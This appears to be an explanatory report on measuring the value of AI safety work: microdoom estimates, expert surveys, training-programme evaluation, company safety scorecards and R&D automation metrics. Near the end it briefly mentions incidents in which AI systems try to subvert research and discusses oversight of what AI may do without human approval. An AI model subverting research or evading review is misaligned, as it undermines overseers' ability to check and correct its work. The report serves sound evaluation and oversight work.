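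### Microdooms and basis points

A more direct approach is to estimate how much an intervention lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe. A basis point is one-hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. Unlike the QARY, both units count any law, research or training that reduces the risk.

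The simplest estimate of the impact of one more career in AI safety assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that each newcomer contributes equally. Dividing 10 points by 9,650 newcomers gives about 0.001 points each, or 10 microdooms.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 10 points are a guess. The calculation also assumes that the field can use 10,000 people as well as it uses 351, that the newcomer does not take a job someone equally good would have done, and that more safety work never makes things worse. Different assumptions give different answers. If returns diminish, and 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 points, the next person averts 49 microdooms. If the existing 350 people already lower the risk by 10 points and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, the typical person averts 31 microdooms and the average is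 286.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 estimate by a first-year university student, finds a far smaller effect but still assigns it a large value. It equates one new safety researcher with donations of $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, and that each doubling of all safety research so far cuts that risk by 5%. The estimate also counts future generations, which brings the number of people at stake to about 90 billion. These figures imply that the whole career averts only a few hundredths of a microdoom, about 300 times less than the linear estimate. One reason is that the student expected advanced AI to arrive after less than four years of work.

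In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that the student had cited for the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. The student's result is proportional to this probability, so this correction alone would raise the result about 33-fold, to roughly $170 million a year. The student added a note about the error but left the rest of the article unchanged. The original $5.1 million a year had not looked obviously wrong, because there was no observed result to compare it with. The student had no measurement for the 5% either, and took it from the low end of a range that a forum commenter had suggested.

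Several commenters on the article objected that safety work might do harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student asked whether the model should include a 90% chance that doubling the workforce cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That would lower the expected reduction in risk from 10% to 8%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected reduction would be zero, however many lives were at stake. One commenter thought that anyone planning a career in safety should first be able to explain how past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. That seems to me good advice for modellers too, because mistaking the direction of an effect distorts a ranking more than misjudging its size.

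Economists know more about what a reduction in risk would be worth than about how to achieve it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use to value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output each year, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". Funders need to know that effectiveness to choose between projects. One estimate of what technical safety research costs per basis point of risk reduction runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, a roughly 700-fold range.

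Nobody can check afterwards how many microdooms an intervention averted. If the risk is 20%, averting 10 microdooms lowers it to 19.999%, and humanity will observe only one outcome, which can't show which figure was right. An evaluator can check steps along the way, such as whether a bill passed or a laboratory adopted a technique, but has to guess how much each step lowers the risk.

### Asking experts

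Experts can judge laws, audits and training methods in one questionnaire, without a formula to connect them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk, or answered "I don't know" or "not feasible". Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

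| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Input and output filters | 51–84% |
| Training models to be harmless | 37–51% |

One overall score per measure would mislead, because experts can rate the same measure differently for different risks. In the case of filters, 84% of the experts agreed that they would work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 51% agreed that they would work against harm to democratic processes. Harmlessness training, which includes the kind of retraining that safety benchmarks measure most easily, came last or close to last for three of the four risks.

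These percentages show how many experts favoured each measure, but not how much they expected it to help. If 91% of experts think incident reporting helps a little and 51% think another measure would halve the risk, the second could be the better choice. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. For disruption of critical sectors such as energy or digital infrastructure, risk assessment scored 82% and outside audits 79%, a difference of two people. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the survey may have missed people who know how the measures work in practice.

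Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions make the answers easier to compare, but they leave out much of what a funder has to judge. A grant to campaign for mandatory audits might produce no law, or a weak one that companies satisfy with paperwork.

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts about the size of the risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from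 negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
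|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. Taken literally, the estimates imply that mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by more than 9 percentage points, or about 95,000 in a million.

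A loss of $100 billion is far short of the end of humanity, so that figure should not be read as 95,000 microdooms. The estimates depend heavily on the definition used. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The choice of experts may also matter, since specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

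The larger problem for ranking interventions is that the researchers didn't specify the pragmatic mitigations. They kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. A funder therefore can't divide the 9-point reduction between audits, filters and research grants. The researchers also didn't ask which measures work. The results can't show that the risks with the largest reductions are the easiest to reduce, because a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described the results to Burnham as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now", which is a more modest use than ranking grants.

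Part of the forecast can eventually be checked. Even with mitigation, the probabilities for the 24 risks add up to more than 1.5, so on average at least one or two of them should reach the catastrophic level by September 2030. If none does, the estimates will look too high, though the risks are related and many could fail to occur for the same reason. The estimated benefit of mitigation will remain a matter of opinion, because it is the difference between two scenarios and only one of them can happen.

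### Do funders use a common unit?

No large funder is known to rank all its AI safety grants in QARYs or microdooms. The Center for AI Safety used QARYs to help evaluate its own programmes for students and professionals, and described the models as a starting point for discussion. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of what donations to different safety charities achieve. Michael Dickens, the first to answer, said there was no such service. He thought rough estimates were still worth making, although anyone making them would have to invent many of the inputs and readers would disagree about them.

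Funders do use numbers in private. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year, said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates as part of its method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to a common scale. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, each adviser states how much value another dollar to each applicant would add, and the advisers adjust these figures after discussion. The fund can then compare a research group with a policy group. But the scale records how much the advisers value each grant, and nobody can check it against harm prevented.

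Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, suggested in the same discussion that large funders have little reason to publish their estimates, because they get their money either way and publishing criticism of colleagues in a small field is uncomfortable. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added that the estimates go out of date quickly. An election can change the value of an organisation that works with one political party, and research topics can go out of fashion within a few years. She said one of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years.

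Chen and Marcus Abramovitch have since published a ranking of AI safety channels on YouTube. They multiply viewing time by scores for audience quality, the accuracy of the message and how well it fits the cause, then compare the result with the cost. Like a QARY, this combines a number anyone can check with weights that depend on judgement. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three quality scores but objects that viewing time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. In April 2026 Chen said Manifund had no similar analyses on the way.

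Most decisions still depend on a few people's judgement. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Most of this money is held up until a very small number of advisers can find and vet projects.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more limited use of numbers in reply to Trazzi. He thinks any single ranking will fail because people disagree about fundamentals, but that evaluators could estimate what another $1 million would achieve under a particular set of assumptions. They could then group donors by worldview and work out what makes sense for each group. For example, donors who expect powerful AI within three years would see a ranking that gives little value to high-school fellowships,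 and it would differ from the ranking for donors who expect powerful AI in thirty years.

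## Do AI safety training programmes work, and how could anyone tell?

A training programme's score in quality-adjusted research years depends on how much the training changed people's work, and the Center for AI Safety had to estimate that by informally asking people. Most programmes have no better evidence. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 fellowships, courses and research camps publish about their results. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

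A lot of money now depends on such claims. Kairos (2026), which runs mentoring schemes and workshops for newcomers to the field, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, has raised $71 million, about twice the figure Thomas-Walters found.

### Placement rates, surveys and publications

Training programmes usually advertise a placement rate, the share of former participants who now work in AI safety. In November 2026 BlueDot Impact was advertising that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. It did not define an impactful role, or say how many graduates it had counted or how it had traced them. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a course description, says that the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds now work to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be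 2,500. Both figures could be right, for instance if the 25% comes only from recent courses, but readers cannot check.

BlueDot Impact published much better evidence in *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, for which staff followed up the 342 people who had received an offer for one course. They judged from the application forms that 18 of these people were already working on AI safety. Two years later, through a survey and a search of public profiles, they found 123 (36%) working on it roughly full-time. This is a strict measure because the 342 include people who dropped out.

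The evaluation also shows that a programme may be responsible for only a small part of its placement rate. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course got them into the field sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. So the course may have brought in up to 20 people, about 6% of those with an offer. At £440 per student, the cost is about £1,200 for each person working in the field and at least £7,500 for each person the course brought into it. Some of the 20 may have become interested because of ChatGPT, which came out during those two years, rather than the course. Outcomes for the 108 applicants who got no offer could have shown how many people enter the field without the course, but BlueDot did not report them.

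MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, published a survey of its early cohorts in 2024. Only 72 alumni (46%) replied, of whom 78% were doing alignment research. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing such research, to about 90%, if all of them were. More recently, Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS, said that 80% of alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety. A MATS recruitment notice gives about 80% for "alumni" without a cutoff date, so the same figure now seems to cover people who have had much less time to find a job.

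Surveys can also ask participants what would have happened without the programme. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Pooling the two answers obscures how much difference participants thought the programme made, because someone who thought it made little could still honestly tick "possibly".

Participants may also like a programme that doesn't work. A guest article on NextBillion, a development website, describes an advice service for farmers. More farmers would recommend the service than would not, but a randomised trial found that it did not increase their knowledge of good farming practice.

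Publications are easier to verify, but the count depends on what qualifies as a publication and how long people have had to publish. The most common kind among MATS alumni was a post on the web forum LessWrong. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) counts at least one publication for 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort and for 12 of 87 in a later one. The earlier cohort had about two years to publish and the later one about six months, so the drop is weak evidence about the programme's quality.

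Kairos found about 80 of its former participants in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked every match by hand, so the count is fairly reliable. However, there is no total number of participants to compare it with, and one Kairos programme alone expects to take more than 500 people in its current round. Kairos credits itself with a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had attended no other programme, but they might have found another if Kairos had not existed.

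Ordinary colleges report graduate outcomes more carefully than AI safety programmes do. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports that 98% of its graduate students were in work or further study. It also gives a "knowledge rate" of 65%, meaning that the college had traced 192 of 294 people. Only 66 of them had answered the survey, and the college found the other 126 through LinkedIn and similar sources, which an AI safety programme could use just as easily.

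### How selection produces a good placement rate

Better tracing would still leave the main problem. Programmes choose their participants, and the qualities that get someone admitted also help them find a job. Here are two invented programmes with 20 places each:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have entered AI safety anyway | 16 | 4 |
| Entered AI safety after the programme | 16 | 8 |
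| Published placement rate | 80% | 40% |
| People added to the field | 0 | 4 |

Suppose Programme A admits the strongest and most committed applicants but doesn't improve their chances of being placed, while Programme B admits people with weaker prospects and doubles their chances. A funder who ranks the programmes by placement rate will choose A. If funders keep doing this, B will learn to recruit the people who need it least, which will raise its placement rate but reduce its effect.

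Comparing A's participants with everyone it rejected would not help much. If only 20% of rejected applicants entered the field, A would seem to have raised the chance by 60 percentage points. Braven, an American career programme for students, makes a similar comparison in its *Impact Report*. Within six months, 57% of its graduates had a strong first job or a place in graduate school, against 45% of their peers nationally. The 12-point gap includes any differences between the two groups that existed before the programme, as well as any effect of Braven's teaching.

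MATS shows signs of strong selection. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, and people that keen may well have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked a later cohort what they would have done that winter instead, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with one. In the two latest cohorts that the publication analysis covers, a fellow's publication record before MATS was the best predictor of whether they published afterwards.

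### Following the applicants who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the later careers of the last applicants admitted to a programme and the first ones rejected. Most programmes could do this with data they already hold, since they score their applicants and reject most of them. The two groups are probably about equally able, so a large difference between their careers would be evidence that the programme caused it.

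The full version of this method is a regression discontinuity design. An evaluator plots each applicant's outcome, such as whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, against their application score. Outcomes should improve with score on both sides of the cutoff, so the evaluator fits a trend to each side and looks for a jump at the cutoff. The health inspectors who looked for a break in ambulance response times at eight minutes used similar reasoning. Social scientists have applied the method to early-career research grants and to a start-up accelerator, both of which resemble a fellowship.

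It works best where the ranking near the cutoff is mostly noise, and some evidence suggests that it is. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) finds that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. That analysis covers only people who got in. Application scores would probably predict more across the whole pool, where applicants differ more, but those near a cutoff, like those who got in, are much alike.

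Small cohorts are a serious limitation. With 20 people on each side of the cutoff and about half of them entering the field, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. If ten programmes pooled their results, they would have 200 people on each side and a margin of about 10 points. They would need to agree on what counts as a placement, which is a good practical reason for standard metrics. They would also need fresh consent from past applicants or another documented legal basis, because people applied to get a place, not to take part in a study.

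A rejected applicant may join another programme. The comparison then measures what one fellowship adds over the next-best fellowship, and all of them could look useless even if having at least one matters a great deal. Rejection may also discourage people, which would make the programme look better than it is.

The comparison can also make displacement look like growth. Suppose two equally good applicants to a fellowship want the same job. The fellowship admits one of them, who gets the job because of it. The evaluator records one placement for the admitted applicant and none for the other, but the field has no more people than it would have had without the fellowship. Finding out whether this happens requires asking employers whom they would have hired instead. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to addressing this question, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which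 reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

Displacement is more likely where applicants outnumber jobs. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes in 2026, and thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, many junior research jobs that went to fellows would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. A fellowship might still save employers time by finding and screening candidates, but a placement rate does not measure that.

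### Lotteries and outcomes fixed in advance

A lottery among near-equal applicants gives stronger evidence. A programme with 100 places could fill 70 as usual, then draw the last 30 at random from the next 60 applicants. The only systematic difference between those admitted and those rejected in the draw would be what the programme did for them, so the evaluator would not have to trust the application scores. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error is still about 25 percentage points, so the programme would need to repeat the lottery over several rounds.

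Some people think a lottery is unfair to applicants at a critical point in their careers. It is less unfair if the programme announces it beforehand and can't tell the 60 apart. Other fields randomise opportunities that matter at least as much. For example, Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan students go to university in Germany, has results from a randomised trial as well as its own surveys.

A lottery shows nothing about the 70 applicants who were certain of a place, and it can't detect displacement either.

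Registering outcomes in advance makes it harder for evaluators to choose a flattering measure afterwards. In the 2024 MATS survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% were researching independently. The success rate is 49% or 78% depending on whether independent researchers count, and either rule is defensible if the evaluator picks it before seeing the results. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's proposal pointed out that a programme could run the near-miss comparison privately and publish it only if it looked good. A public, dated plan makes that harder. It also helps if the person who looks up each career does not know who got in. None of this removes selection effects, so a registered placement rate still doesn't show how much the programme helped.

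### Does the work matter too much to stop and measure?

Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, gave several reasons for doubting that a trial would be worth it. The first is that MATS aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there without it. That aim is reasonable, but an evaluator can still test whether MATS speeds people up, by comparing how long admitted and near-miss applicants take to reach their first safety job. For now, the evidence is again what alumni report: 10% told MATS that it had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

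Without a comparison group, a programme could easily take credit for participants progressing faster for other reasons. Kairos reports that its most promising participants now start doing useful work after five to nine months, whereas it used to expect one to three years. It attributes most of the change to people feeling that the problem is more urgent.

Kidd also said that mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers, good mentors are scarcer than good applicants, and they would not accept fellows picked by lottery. This is a strong objection to randomising at MATS, but it doesn't rule out the near-miss comparison. In 2026 each mentor or team ranked its own applicants, offered places to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the last applicant on each list who got an offer with the first who never did, and pool the results across roughly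 100 mentors without changing any decisions.

His third reason was that the results that matter most, such as new organisations and leading research roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he thinks the field has only a few years before AI matches human abilities. This delay counts against a new trial but not against a retrospective study, since MATS has run cohorts since 2021 and the careers of its early applicants are already visible. Thomas-Walters replied that a wartime mentality is an argument for the retrospective design.

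Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 may well have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that ML4Good runs the programme mostly for them. Comparing the 15th- and 16th-ranked applicants would leave out these top participants.

Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme's effect may be largest near the cutoff. That is possible, but a small effect on an exceptional person can still matter more than a large effect on a typical one. If someone's career is worth 100 typical ones, improving it by 5% is worth five typical careers. She accepts that her design estimates the effect only at the cutoff. That estimate can help a funder decide whether a fellowship should grow from 60 places to 70, but it isn't enough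 to decide whether the fellowship should exist.

Kidd's best argument is that the harm a programme prevents can't be seen and that near-term proxies may be misleading. Some people in the field use the term "hidden failure" for a project that wins users, citations and funding without doing any good, while the people running it believe it works. An empty course is much easier to notice than a full one that sends its graduates to work on the wrong problem, or on a solution that will fail. Kidd mentioned training models on human feedback, a standard method that some researchers think has made the world safer and others think has made it more dangerous. A fellowship that produced a hundred experts in this method would have an excellent placement rate whichever group is right.

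Studies of careers cannot settle that dispute, but they can detect one kind of failure, which is when a fellowship changes neither what its participants do nor how soon they do it. Such a fellowship has few ways to reduce harm apart from the research participants finish during it.

### Who should do the evaluating?

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors, Arb Research, judged that 5–10% of participants were plausibly additions to the field. In a funding appeal, AI Safety Camp cited Arb's preliminary estimate that each new researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000. Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to make a lot of progress may not have needed the camp to do so.

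The camp was close to shutting down for lack of money when it published that estimate. Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programmes tend to publish the least detail. Kidd suggested that this is because a programme that raises money easily has little incentive to pay for an outside study. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in depth several times without publishing the results. He said these private reviews might be better than an independent one, because Coefficient Giving employs most of the experienced evaluators in the field.

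Critics replied that grantmakers try to pick the best available grant, not to measure what a programme caused. GiveWell relies on specialists to measure that. Other donors, applicants and rival programmes also can't learn from private reviews or correct them. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, and said he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if he had no conflict of interest. He still worried about staffing, because the evaluators would need to understand both AI safety strategy and statistics, and grantmakers already struggle to hire such people.

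There have been small attempts at the public service Trazzi asked for. *GiveWell for AI Safety* is based on about 20 hours of thought about whether Manifund could provide it. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, announced a public database of funding opportunities where people can also signal which projects they trust. The database would help donors find projects, but many colleagues can trust a project that is failing in ways they don't see.

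GiveWell can check its forecasts against results more fully than any AI safety evaluator can. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that when GiveWell staff revisited a cash-transfer programme in Nigeria, they found it about twice as cost-effective as they had forecast, partly because the programme had grown and partly because the currency had fallen. An evaluator of AI safety fellowships could check forecasts about costs and careers in the same way, but not forecasts about catastrophes averted.

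Data on participants' careers may soon be easier to get. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who consent to share their information, and hopes it will also help track what programmes achieve. After Thomas-Walters published her findings, ML4Good released an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim to include one for its next cohort.

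## How are companies' safety practices scored, and what do the scores reward?

AI companies publish far more about themselves than training programmes do, including safety frameworks, test results and staff policies. Two public scorecards turn this material into numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on how responsibly they manage risk. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score 13 developers on how much they disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.)

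### From evidence to a score

For the AI Safety Index, staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, news reports, and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and each decided how much each indicator should count. With an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, the institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

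| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
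| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies all get their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The six domains count equally, so openness partly makes up for the lack of a plan. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators measure whether a company signed a public commitment or submitted a report, including whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

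The transparency index leaves much less to judgement. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and the effects. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its draft scores and considered its reply.

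The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lead the AI Safety Index, were in a middle group that averaged 36. Fixed questions make the scores easier to reproduce, but a company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing the level of risk at which it would act.

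The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much less open companies have become, because the indicators also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

### One policy, from document to grade

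Employees may be the first to notice that a company is ignoring a danger, so three of the AI Safety Index's indicators are about whistleblowing. They cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic publishes its policy, which covers breaches of its safety framework. The institute's staff judged the policy's quality by scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards.

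| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report a concern | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average of the five groups | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Staff gave 0 wherever they found no information, so a zero can mean that a company lacks a practice or just hasn't described it. Anthropic got 0 and OpenAI got 10 on whether they confirm receipt of a report within seven days. Anthropic could raise its average by 0.4 points, more than its lead over OpenAI, by adding one sentence that promises this confirmation. Its score would go up even if it already did this for every report, or if it never kept the promise.

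The experts saw these figures alongside evidence on the other governance indicators. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The first three companies' policies scored almost the same, so other evidence must have made most of the difference between their grades. Some experts pointed to complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and to Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company. The experts' freedom was useful here because it let them mark down a company whose conduct did not match its policy. But outsiders cannot work out how much the 5.7 contributed to Anthropic's B, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

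### Do companies change what they do, or only what they publish?

The transparency index measures disclosure, not safety. A company that discloses its risk thresholds gets the point no matter how high they are. On some indicators, such as energy use, it can get the point by saying it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what companies do, since it also considers lawsuits, safety tests and documented incidents. But the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and the index leaves out practices they rarely discuss, such as spending to protect models from theft. Neither index can show how much a practice lowers risk. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm would provide some evidence, but none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model that the institute assessed.

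Companies publish more when they are scored. For the 2024 transparency index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025, companies' replies to their draft scores added 9.71 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average. Not all of that gain was new disclosure, because some replies corrected or clarified earlier information. The influence of scoring also depends on companies' willingness to take part, and the number that submitted reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025.

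The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that the AI Safety Index is meant to put pressure on companies' reputations. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had taken part in the index's survey for the first time, which gave the public new information. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

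There is much less evidence that scoring changes practice. Several companies gained points in 2024 by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but required no change in how they worked. Five companies have since published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines were approaching, so the law may have influenced them more than either index did.

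Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic still has the highest grade for its safety framework, which the experts judged the most detailed. A company can therefore score well for a thorough document while promising less than it used to. Publishing the document is still useful, because outsiders could not otherwise have noticed the weaker pledges.

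### Fourteen imperfect metrics

AI developers increasingly use AI to do their own research and development (R&D). This could speed up safety research, but it could also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities and produce more work than people can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track these effects and describes the weaknesses of each. Chan and colleagues do not combine the metrics into a score, because they expect each one to make up for weaknesses in others.

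One metric is the capital share of R&D spending, which is computing costs divided by total R&D spending. If AI takes over researchers' work, a company should spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries. Most companies could calculate this share from their existing accounts. But the share can also rise without any more automation. If a company spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else, its capital share is 60%, and a 50% increase in the price of computing would raise that to 69%. A large training run would also raise it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading this metric together with a breakdown of how the company uses its computers. A shift towards running AI systems inside the company would be better evidence of automation.

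Another metric is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing the code of a live product or starting a training run. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so compiling the list should be fairly easy. But written permissions may not match practice, for example if staff approve everything without reading it. To find out how well review works, a company could take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, record what kind of review each item had, and count the defects found later. That takes more effort, and some defects may never be found.

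Some of these numbers would reveal a company's strategy or weak points. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, for four of the metrics: the capital share, the use of computing power, the role of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. Confidentiality would remove the temptation to make a figure look better for a public ranking. Companies might still understate automation if they feared government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check or collect the figures.

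Even accurate figures could come too late, because most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened. One task that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research, might also hold back progress. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### What companies must report by law

American states have begun to require some of the practices that earn points on the scorecards. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) and, for the White House accord, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

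| Rule | Start | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
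| White House accord (voluntary, six companies) | Signed September 2026 | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027 |

These rules mostly require documents and incident reports, not measurements of risk. For example, Chan and colleagues note that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company can do that without reporting any of the 14 metrics.

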